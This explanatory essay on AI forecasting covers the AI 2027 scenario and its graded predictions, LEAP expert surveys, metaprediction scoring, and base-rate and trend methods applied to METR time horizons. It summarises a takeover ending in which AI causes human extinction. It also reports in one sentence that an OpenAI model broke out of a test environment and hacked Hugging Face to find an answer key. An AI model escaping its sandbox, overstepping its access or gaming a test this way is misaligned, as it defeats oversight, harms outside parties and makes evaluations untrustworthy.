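The 11% is also the chance of this exact story, and other stories could lead to the same ending. Six mutually exclusive stories with that ending, each as likely as this one, would give it a 64% chance. Finding a weak step in a story about AI takeover therefore makes that story less likely, but may barely change the chance of a takeover. The same is true of stories in which everything turns out well.

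### How AI 2027 was written

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, appeared on 3 April 2025. It describes an invented American company, OpenBrain, that builds the world's largest data centres while its rivals follow 3–9 months behind. During 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

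Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also co-wrote AI 2027, but the 2021 scenario did anticipate American controls on chip exports to China and AI systems that reason step by step.

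The five authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and wrote it again. They drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play the parts of companies and governments) and comments from more than 100 people. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more entertaining.

The AI 2027 team says it wasn't aiming for any particular ending. It first reached a "race" ending, in which AI development continues at full speed and humanity dies out. It then wrote a "slowdown" ending from roughly the same starting point to show a more hopeful outcome. In the scenario, a committee of officials and company leaders decides between the two by a vote of six to four. In the slowdown ending, China's Communist Party gives way to pro-democracy protests, the United States in effect controls a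 world government, and people settle the solar system. The team has since summed up the scenario's outcome as either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so it apparently worries about even the hopeful ending.

### How readers took it

Millions of people read AI 2027, including the American vice-president, JD Vance, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours. Some evidently took the title for a deadline. In November 2025 its authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying they did not know when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can) would arrive. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, so they thought such AI would probably not exist by the end of 2027.

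Kokotajlo and colleagues said from the start that their scenario was one of many possible futures, and compared their task to predicting how a third world war would go. They also said their goal was predictive accuracy, and the story's dates and charts make that goal easier to remember.

Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, criticizes this mixture in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She found it hard to tell which parts of the story the authors stood behind, because few claims were visibly tied to their research. She also objects to a chart on the website that showed a single line even though the authors acknowledged very wide uncertainty, because she thinks people will remember the line. Her interviewer suspected that if a predicted event failed to happen, the authors would say that the general trend still held.

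### How the story has held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), which compares the first months of the story with what happened. On quantitative measures, they found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, a preliminary analysis with more data put the figure at about 75%. At 65%, a year of the story takes about 18 months in reality, and at 75% it takes 16.

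| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 (starting from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when a leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated progress on the software test. They predicted that the best score by the end of 2025 would be 88%, but it was 81%.

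The overall grade depends partly on how the predictions are averaged. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they thought the lower figure was a better guide. They also checked the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, but they published the spreadsheet behind the grades.

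They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. As in the story, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025, and few people used them. In the July interview, Kokotajlo said that the world was still roughly following the story, with two differences. An OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key, which was more serious than anything that goes wrong in the story's 2026. The American government had also been more willing to restrain AI companies than he expected, whereas in AI 2027 the leading company wins the government over.

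At 65% of the predicted pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the 65% and 75% figures measure only the pace of the scenario's early events, which were the easiest to extrapolate from existing trends. They provide little evidence about whether AI systems will turn on people or whether a committee will ever hold the deciding vote.

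### Can a story bring about what it describes?

Huang's main objection is to the attempt to predict AI outcomes accurately, which she called "highly counterproductive for good outcomes" because it makes the future seem like something that happens to people. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found AI 2027 depressing. Huang wanted AI 2027 to show where people could still change the course of events. She also thinks a prediction can help make itself true. For example, investors fund whatever everyone expects to succeed, and it then succeeds because of the money.

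Huang also reports Kokotajlo's reply that the authors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and doubted they had enough influence to do so. They planned to publish a positive vision and policy proposals later, which would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. Kokotajlo also preferred a broad public discussion to persuading a few powerful people in private, since he thinks there are "no adults in the room". Huang answered that Kokotajlo probably underrates his influence, and that the authors could have waited and published everything together.

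Some historical evidence supports her view. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that in 1960, 90% of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. The attack never happened, but planning for it encouraged the military to keep its weapons ready for immediate launch, which may have made an accidental war more likely. A story about a race with China could similarly persuade officials in both countries that they have to race.

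But a warning can also prevent what it describes. If AI 2027 led governments to slow AI down, progress would fall further behind the story's schedule and its authors' grade would drop, even though they got what they wanted. Nobody has measured which effect has been larger. Kokotajlo's doubts about his influence are harder to accept now that the vice-president has read the story.

### Different stories about AI

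The promised positive vision, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, make AI research public and let companies in other countries catch up. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, so the change in title from *AI 2027* to *AI 2040* doesn't mean they have moved their forecast back by 13 years. They give the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does, so the chance that the plan is adopted and works is about 4–17%.

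The authors intend the plan's effects as predictions, but not the plan itself. Kokotajlo admitted in the interview that readers find it hard to tell which parts are predictions. In the story, for instance, the American government pays its own citizens a larger dividend from AI than it pays foreigners. The authors expect this, but they would prefer equal payments in the long run.

Other groups have written sets of contrasting scenarios instead of a single main story. The think tank CFG arranged its AI scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control the most advanced systems. In "The Plateau", models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors, a shortage of data holds back progress, and American investment stalls while Europe gains ground. That has not happened, as even 65% of the pace in AI 2027 is far from a plateau. But a slow future belongs in a contrasting set whether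 or not it is likely, so the miss counts against CFG much less than if it had published "The Plateau" as its best guess. In November 2026, *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026) offered business leaders another set, on the grounds that recent signs pointed in very different directions.

### What a scenario can be evidence for

If someone can describe in detail how an outcome would come about, without contradicting known facts, that is some evidence that the outcome is possible, but not strong evidence, because a writer can skip the step that would fail. Huang found such a gap in AI 2027, where employers replace workers as soon as AI is good enough, although real managers may hesitate for years.

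Failing to write a convincing story can be more informative. The AI Futures Project recommends that people who propose an AI policy try to write a detailed, believable account in which it succeeds. They think most proposals would fail this test because supporters would discover obstacles or side effects they had overlooked. AI 2040 is their attempt to write such an account for their own plan.

Dates and figures in a scenario also let readers judge how well its writers forecast. Readers can now see that Kokotajlo's team overestimated the score on one software test and slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, and can use that record to decide how much to trust the team's next forecasts.

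A story's coherence is poor evidence of how likely it is. The staff of the invented college can use the story in their top left box to test the bookkeeping course even if they don't believe the story. To decide how much to spend on replacing the course, they also need to estimate the probability of that world, which requires defining "most office jobs disappear".

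## How can a vague "maybe" become a question that can be checked?

Two people could agree that "AI may transform science" and still expect very different futures. One might be thinking of a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the other of chemists who write their grant applications faster. To find out whether they disagree, they need a question whose answer both would accept once the outcome is known.

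To write a question that can be checked, forecasters name an outcome, set a threshold for it, and choose a date and a source that will supply the answer. These rules are the question's resolution criteria. Forecasters then imagine putting the question to a clairvoyant who knows the whole future. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what they meant, the question needs more work. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock describe this clairvoyance test in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). In their example, "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, and "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. The second question is much easier to check, but it doesn't ask quite the same thing, since people can marry without love or fall in love with someone else.

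### Four questions about science

Here are four attempts to make "AI may transform science" checkable. The first three adapt questions from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The fourth is invented.

| Question | Source of the answer | What it leaves out |
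|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030? | Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose the problems | Every science except mathematics |
| What percentage of 2030 papers in physics, materials science and medicine will mention an AI method in the abstract? | A repeat of a 2024 study that counted keywords | Whether AI made the research any better |
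| What percentage of 2040 sales of newly approved American drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI? | Official approvals and company sales figures | Discoveries that nobody sells |
| At the end of 2035, will more than half of a panel of 100 senior scientists say that AI has transformed their field? | A survey of the panel | What each scientist means by "transformed" |

A clairvoyant would probably have to ask what "substantially help" means in the mathematics question, since an AI system might supply the main idea or only check the last step. The source used to settle the question matters too. Suppose a journal publishes an AI system's solution to one of the problems in June 2029. If the question depends on the Clay Institute awarding its prize, the solution will come too late to count, because the institute's rules require a two-year wait after publication. The solution could still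 count if the question depends on whether specialists accept it.

Anyone can answer the question about papers by searching the abstracts for a list of keywords. But the count would include a paper about why an AI method failed and miss one whose authors relied on AI without mentioning it. It might even fall if AI became as ordinary as word processing, because authors might stop mentioning it.

The drug question has a subtler fault. LEAP's criteria count a drug if its developers made significant use of AI in work that probably wouldn't have happened without AI capabilities from after 2022. Even a clairvoyant might struggle to judge this, because knowing the whole future doesn't reveal what would have happened without those capabilities.

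Sharper wording can reveal disagreement that a vague "maybe" hides. LEAP's experts could all have agreed that AI may transform science, but a quarter of them put AI's share of new drug sales in 2040 at 10% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more.

The drug question has no threshold, because a cut-off of 25%, for example, would treat a share of 24% the same as a share of zero. The institute instead asked for a middle estimate, a low figure that the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 25% chance of exceeding. Its scoring rule for the low figure penalizes guessing too high three times as heavily as guessing too low by the same amount. If a panellist's low figure is 10%, the penalty is 0.75 × 4 = 3 points when the real share is 6%, and 0.25 × 4 = 1 point when it is 14%. Panellists therefore do best, on average, by reporting the figures they actually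 believe, as they do with the Brier score.

Resolution criteria also have to cover what happens if the source of the answer changes or disappears. Another LEAP question concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI models. If Epoch AI changes the original problems, the Forecasting Research Institute will pay for a test on the old ones. If Epoch AI stops reporting scores because models solve nearly all the problems, the institute will consult at least three outside experts. Careful vetting still misses some problems. The institute dropped a question about AI tutoring in schools from its analysis because panellists had read it in opposite ways.

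### Easy to settle or worth asking

The keyword count is the easiest of the four science questions to settle and probably matters least. The panel's verdict is closest to what people want to know, but it depends on an undefined word. Scoblic and Tetlock describe the same problem in foreign policy. Good forecasters can estimate the chance that a skirmish with the Chinese navy will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year. Officials would rather know how much China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, but nobody can define "threaten" or "interests" precisely enough for a forecast.

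Questions about office work involve the same trade-off. The institute asked LEAP's panellists how the number of white-collar jobs in the United States would change, using six occupations to represent those jobs: financial managers, human resources specialists, architects, lawyers, public relations specialists and software developers. Government statistics will provide the answer. The median expert expected 2% growth between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. But the six occupations don't include bookkeepers or office clerks, and a fall in the total wouldn't show whether AI or a recession had caused it.

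### Many small questions about one large one

Scoblic and Tetlock propose asking a cluster of small questions that together bear on a large one. Their example starts from four RAND Corporation scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". Early signs of "Triumphant China" might include China controlling a particular disputed island by the end of 2020, its economy growing by more than 10% in 2023, and its state broadcaster attracting more African viewers than Voice of America.

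A cluster of questions can be useful before any of them close. If good forecasters raise the chance that China will seize the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy can respond at once. People who have imagined a scenario also tend to see signs of it everywhere, and precise questions make this harder because they set out in advance exactly what would count as a sign.

A question that can be checked is useful only if its answer is evidence about the larger claim. China did not take Taiwan, and its economy grew by only about 5% in 2023. Neither result is strong evidence about the long run, because even if China were going to succeed eventually, it would probably have fallen short on both.

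A question is useful if a given answer is much more likely in one future than in another. Suppose there is a 95% chance that more than 20% of papers will mention AI methods if AI transforms science, and an 80% chance if it is just a handy tool. A "yes" would then favour transformation by only 1.2 to 1. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that AI-discovered drugs will make up more than a quarter of new drug sales if AI transforms science, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A "yes" would favour transformation by 5 to 1, and a "no" would count against it by 1.8 to 1. These figures are invented, and in practice people would have to estimate them.

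In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) tried the method on three scenarios for 2025, which differed in US-China relations and in how well the American AI industry did. They listed the trends that would lead to each scenario, such as rising tension, and chose measures for each trend. The measures of tension were trade, visas for Chinese citizens, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, registered as forecasters, and *Future Indices* compares their forecasts with a continuation of past trends.

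The forecasters expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the trend. To compare different measures, the researchers divided each gap between forecast and trend by the width of the trend's 95% range. The range for trade was $156 billion wide, so trade scored 0.9. The other three measures scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the average for tension was 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth would have raised the average to 0.8. Page and colleagues did not calculate a total for each scenario, because with so few measures a total would have magnified any mistakes in choosing and weighting them.

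Goods trade between the two countries came to more than $650 billion in 2021, close to the old trend, although relations had hardly improved. The forecasters were wrong about trade, and trade turned out to be a poor measure of tension. A cluster of measures can still be useful when one of them is bad, as long as the others don't share its weakness.

### A scale of impact

Another way to ask a large question is with a graded scale. In his book *On the Edge*, Nate Silver proposed a Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by their effect on society much as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. Each level represents a far bigger effect than the one below. The institute asked LEAP's panellists how likely AI was to reach each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040.

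LEAP's first three surveys were answered by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They were also answered by 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Panellists answer five or six questions roughly every month and explain their reasoning. Experts can earn $2,000 a year, and there are prizes for accuracy and good explanations. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who answered the first survey. When the institute gave their answers less weight to correct for this, the overall results barely changed.

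The panellists first answered the question about the scale in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

| Level of AI's impact by 2040 | Examples | Experts' average, 2025 | Experts' average, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower (technology of the decade or less) | Credit cards, video recorders | 37% | 30% |
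| 8 (technology of the century) | Electricity, cars | 31% | 35% |
| 9 or 10 (technology of the millennium or more) | Agriculture, the rise of humans | 32% | 35% |

In 2026, the experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total of 35% for the top two levels. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, with 34% for level 8, 23% for level 9 and 8.5% for level 10.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2025, superforecasters most often answered that AI would probably be the technology of the decade, but by 2026 their most common answer was the technology of the century.

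The scale makes a change of this size visible, whereas most panellists would have accepted "AI will have a big impact" in both years. But nobody will score the answers. The institute told panellists that the question was inherently subjective and that it would not resolve it. Two people could agree on everything that happens by 2040 and still disagree about whether AI's impact matches that of electricity or agriculture. The levels also measure only the size of the impact, not whether it is good or bad, so someone who gives level 10 a high chance may be hoping for it or dreading it.

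### Slow, moderate or rapid

For another question in its first survey, the institute wrote three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

| | Freelance software jobs | Novels | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | AI can do about half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | Need heavy rewriting by people | Can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional help |
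| Moderate progress | AI can do almost all jobs that take up to five days | Good enough for mainstream publishers after normal editing | Can do both in any American home, as fast as most people |
| Rapid progress | No human freelancer can outperform AI | Worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | Can do both anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched AI's progress. On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, though the question had asked for a share of the panel.

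Yarrow Bouchard, a critic writing online, pointed out that the panellists had predicted a share of a vote, which is different from a probability, as it is in election forecasts. A panellist who was 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" and another who was 99% sure would both write 30%.

A blogger who uses the name titotal took up the argument and worked through some examples. Here is a similar one. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The average share she should expect is

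0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%.

Her best answer is 35% because the institute scores such answers by squared error. If it scored them by the size of the error without squaring it, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely. Her probability of rapid progress is 23%, which differs from both figures. Her best answer under the squared rule would also be 23% if she expected the whole panel to get it right, because 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%.

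Nobody can recover the panellists' real probabilities from the published averages, partly because the panellists probably didn't all answer the same question. At least one superforecaster said he gave his own probability of rapid progress instead of a predicted share of the panel. The mistake was easy to make because the descriptions ran to several pages and nothing at the end reminded people of the question.

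By early December the institute had corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended asking experts to predict the panel's choice, because researchers can check the answer in 2030 and even a panellist who would choose "rapid" whatever happened can give a useful one. Karger also said the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, since each rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, but titotal replied that the question was one of only a few in LEAP about AI progress in general, so people were especially likely to quote it.

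Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario was far from slow. Someone who expected AI to improve only a little by 2030 had no suitable option, and calling such large advances "slow" might make panellists expect more progress than they otherwise would. Bouchard put the chance of AI having the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at less than 1 in 1,000.

Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that the question was about the *best* match, so "slow" included anything slower than the description. More scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and other LEAP questions, including the one about the Technological Richter Scale, covered a wider range. He also noted that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. But he agreed that the report should have said "best match", and the institute added the phrase.

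The slow scenario no longer looks bold, at least for software. It requires AI to do only about half of eight-hour jobs. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a human expert just over three hours. Bouchard's criticism of the design is stronger than the prediction. A one-line fourth option, "slower than all of these", would have let readers distinguish people who expected the slow scenario from people who expected almost no progress.

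The institute's 2026 survey asked a more careful question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. They then gave a date assuming this would happen, and the median was 2050. These answers are also easy to misread, because someone who gave both would see only a 40% chance (50% of 80%) of the panel agreeing by 2050.

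### Predicting what other people will say

LEAP's scenario question is a metaprediction, a forecast of what other people will later say. Researchers use metapredictions when no outside fact can settle a question, or when the answer will come too late. Experts have little reason to work hard on a forecast for 2100, since nobody will be able to reward them for it. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds that forecasters can't expect a prize for correctly predicting a global catastrophe.

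Questions about policy have a similar problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of whether requiring masks would reduce deaths from COVID-19. Asking people to forecast deaths with and without a mask rule can mislead, because governments tend to introduce such rules when an epidemic is already bad. A forecaster might therefore expect more deaths with the rule while believing that it saves lives. To avoid this, the researchers ask forecasters to imagine that the rule starts immediately and everything else stays the same.

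One way to reward good answers is to divide skilled forecasters into two groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer, and a smaller squared error earns a bigger prize. If forecasters expect the other group to look carefully for the truth, their best prediction of its answer is their own best estimate of the truth.

Rewarding people for matching answers can go wrong if they agree on a lazy one. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could do serious research and all say 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero. Karger and colleagues show that the lazy answer stops being a good strategy if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research, and if they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same figure.

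People may also keep unusual knowledge to themselves. Lehmann describes a game in which two players win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Large groups reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%, so it is safer to use what the article says.

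Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that had answers. They recruited 1,284 people online for ten forecasting tasks. Some were rewarded for matching the real outcomes, some for matching superforecasters' predictions, and some got no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The researchers think the resulting ranking of the policies looks sensible in hindsight.

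These results are encouraging, but Lehmann notes that participants in the first study predicted the answers of a separate team of superforecasters. They may have assumed that team would be close to the truth, so the study doesn't show what happens when two ordinary groups predict each other. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways to reward honest answers without a known truth and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend them yet, mainly because most are so complicated that people can't see how their answers affect their rewards. Simple methods like this one look more promising, but scoring people against the truth is better when it will become known in time.

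Forecasters who are good at predicting other people's forecasts may also have more accurate views of their own. In a tournament on threats to human survival, described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who did worst put it at 7%. The best predictors may have understood the opposing arguments better. But the result is weak evidence that the lower figure is right, because people whose views are close to the average can predict others well just by assuming that everyone agrees with them.

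Metaprediction might also help people choose questions. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest having forecasters predict how informative other forecasters would find a question. These predictions could help someone decide whether drug sales or keyword counts belong in a cluster of questions about science.

The invented panel of 100 scientists also needs a metaprediction, and titotal's advice to the institute suggests how to ask for one. Forecasters could first give their own probability that AI will have transformed science by the end of 2035. Nobody can score that answer, so they could then give the probability that more than half of the panel will say it has, which can be checked against the survey. A forecaster who answers 30% and then 60% probably thinks the panel will be too ready to say that AI has transformed science.

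## How does a forecaster get from a question to a number?

The invented college that trains bookkeepers could turn its worry about office work into a checkable question by asking whether the United States will have less than half as many bookkeepers at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2025. Official statistics will settle the question, but the staff need a probability now. Good forecasters use several methods in turn, because each tends to catch errors that the others miss. According to the blog Slate Star Codex's review of *Superforecasting*, many superforecasters know the formulas of probability but rarely work through them.

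### Starting from a base rate

Slate Star Codex describes how a superforecaster would estimate the chance of war between North and South Korea, starting with the past and then adjusting for details. If the two countries have not fought for about 50 years, the chance of a war in the next ten should be no more than about 20%. North Korea has fewer foreign allies than it used to, which might lower the figure to 15%. Many people start instead with how reckless North Korea seems, and say 90%.

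The probability of a war isn't zero just because the record contains none. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened *s* times in *n* periods, its chance in the next period is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After five decades without a war, the chance of one in the next decade is therefore 1/7, or 14%.

A participant in the Good Judgment Project works through a fuller example in *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*. The question was how a United Nations index of food prices would change in September 2012. The participant counted how often the index had made large and small moves over the previous year, then shifted 10 points towards a rise because of a drought in the United States.

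| Change in the index | Based on past changes | After allowing for the drought |
|---|---|---|
| Up 3% or more | 15% | 20% |
| Up by less than 3% | 30% | 35% |
| No change | 10% | 10% |
| Down by less than 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Down by more than 3% | 15% | 10% |

The index rose by less than 3%, and only three of the nine forecasters in the group got a better score.

The same participant advises people to favour the status quo, because tournament questions are often about changes that are in the news and therefore seem likelier than they are. With AI, the status quo could mean either that the best systems stay as good as they are today or that they keep improving at the usual rate. Recently, anyone who assumed they would stay the same would have done very badly.

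Forecasters may also have to choose between comparison classes for AI questions. The economist James Bessen looked at about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, lift operator. That suggests a very low base rate for the elimination of an occupation such as bookkeeping. But typists and telephone operators may be a better comparison for bookkeepers, since machines took over their main task. Their numbers fell steeply without reaching zero.

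Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy shows how much the choice can matter. Davidson estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 from little more than the fact that researchers had been trying since 1956 without success. He treated each year as one attempt. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *m*, and *n* years have failed, the chance of success in the next *k* years is *k* / (*m* + *n* + *k* − 1). With 64 failed years and 16 to go, this gives:

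| Chance of success in the first year | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

Davidson rejected the top row because nobody in 1956 should have given AI a 50% chance of succeeding within a year. He chose among the other rows by comparing AI with other ambitious research goals and with famous mathematical conjectures. He got higher figures when he counted attempts by the amount of research or computing power, since both were growing fast. His central estimate was about 8%. This estimate was only a starting point, because he deliberately ignored how close AI had come to the goal, and the progress since 2021 should have moved everyone a long way from it.

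When comparison classes give different rates, a forecaster can weight them instead of picking one. Suppose that employment halves in a decade in 1% of all occupations, but in 25% of those whose main task a machine has learned, such as typists. (Both figures are invented.) Someone who is 70% sure that bookkeepers belong in the second class would start with a probability of 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 18%, that bookkeeping employment will halve.

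### Breaking the question into parts

The next method is to split the question into steps and estimate each one, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Slate Star Codex does this for war between North and South Korea. There are about two international incidents a year between them, and almost none lead to war, but any war would almost certainly kill more than 1,000 people because so much artillery is aimed at Seoul. Nearly all the uncertainty is therefore about whether an incident leads to war, so the forecaster can spend most of their time on that step.

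The staff might give a 70% chance that AI can do nearly all of a bookkeeper's work cheaply by 2032. If it can, they might give a 50% chance that most employers will use it by 2035, and if employers do, a 60% chance that they will cut bookkeepers rather than give them other work. Multiplying these gives 21%. The staff should also add the chance that the number of bookkeepers halves in other ways. If they give a 3% chance of that when AI can't do the work, it adds 0.3 × 3%, or about 1 point. The total of 22% is close to the 18% from the base rate. If the total had been 2%, they would have needed to find out why it was so far from the base rate.

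Multiplying the chances of many steps often gives an answer that is far too low. In August 2015, Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each, Trump had about a 2% chance of clearing them all. Trump won the nomination, and though one result can't prove the estimate wrong, the method was flawed because it kept the chance at 50% throughout. A candidate who clears three hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start. If the chances had risen from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the answer would have been 13%.

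Steps can also depend on a shared cause. Suppose a forecast needs four things to happen, each with a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.6⁴, or 13%. But suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that each step has a 90% chance if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all four is now

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ = 33%.

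To avoid this error, forecasters should use only a few steps and estimate the whole question directly as well.

The evidence for decomposition is mixed. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found in 1994 that it helped most when people estimated very large and unfamiliar quantities. Max Henrion and colleagues found in 1993 that it did not make people's probability distributions more accurate.

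### Extending a trend

If a question is about a quantity that people have measured for years, a forecaster can extend the trend. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals soon outgrows an ordinary chart, but it makes a straight line on a log scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. If the quantity is *H* today and keeps doubling every *d* days, it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days.

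The trend that AI forecasters extend most often comes from METR's tests of AI models. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve to show how an AI model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert five hours, and the AI is usually several times faster. METR fits an exponential trend to these horizons because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear one.

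In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. She described her reasoning that March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would turn five hours into 20, so the trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. Because recent progress might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

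Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Even at the old rate, the horizon would double again by September. In March Cotra wrote that her forecast was much too low, and guessed that by the end of the year AI would have a horizon of over 100 hours on such tasks, if anyone could measure it. If her January forecast followed a bell curve on a log scale, it implied a less than 1% chance of 100 hours or more.

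### What the miss teaches

Cotra's answer depended heavily on which years she used to measure the trend. These calculations start from five hours in late November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, and run to the end of 2026.

| Trend | Doubling time | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023, METR's old tasks | 165 days | 27 hours |
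| 2025 only, as of August 2025 | 135 days | 39 hours |
| Since 2023, METR's new tasks | 131 days | 42 hours |

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave the figures of 210 and 135 days five months before Cotra's forecast. Continuing at the 2025 pace gives almost exactly 40 hours, which she thought had only a 20% chance of being too low. The other two figures come from METR (2026), which updated its set of tasks two weeks after her forecast. The update made the trend about 20% faster without any new models, mostly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones.

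The fastest recent trend is not always the best one to use. A single year contains few models, and in her forecasts for 2025 Cotra had *over*estimated progress on almost every benchmark. But if she had given the slow and fast trends equal weight, her median would have been about 27 hours, close to what she said, with at least a quarter of the probability above 39 hours. Her range was a bigger problem than her median. Uncertainty about the doubling time also matters more in longer forecasts. Doubling times of 210 and 131 days give answers that differ by a factor of 2 after one year and nearly 9 after three.

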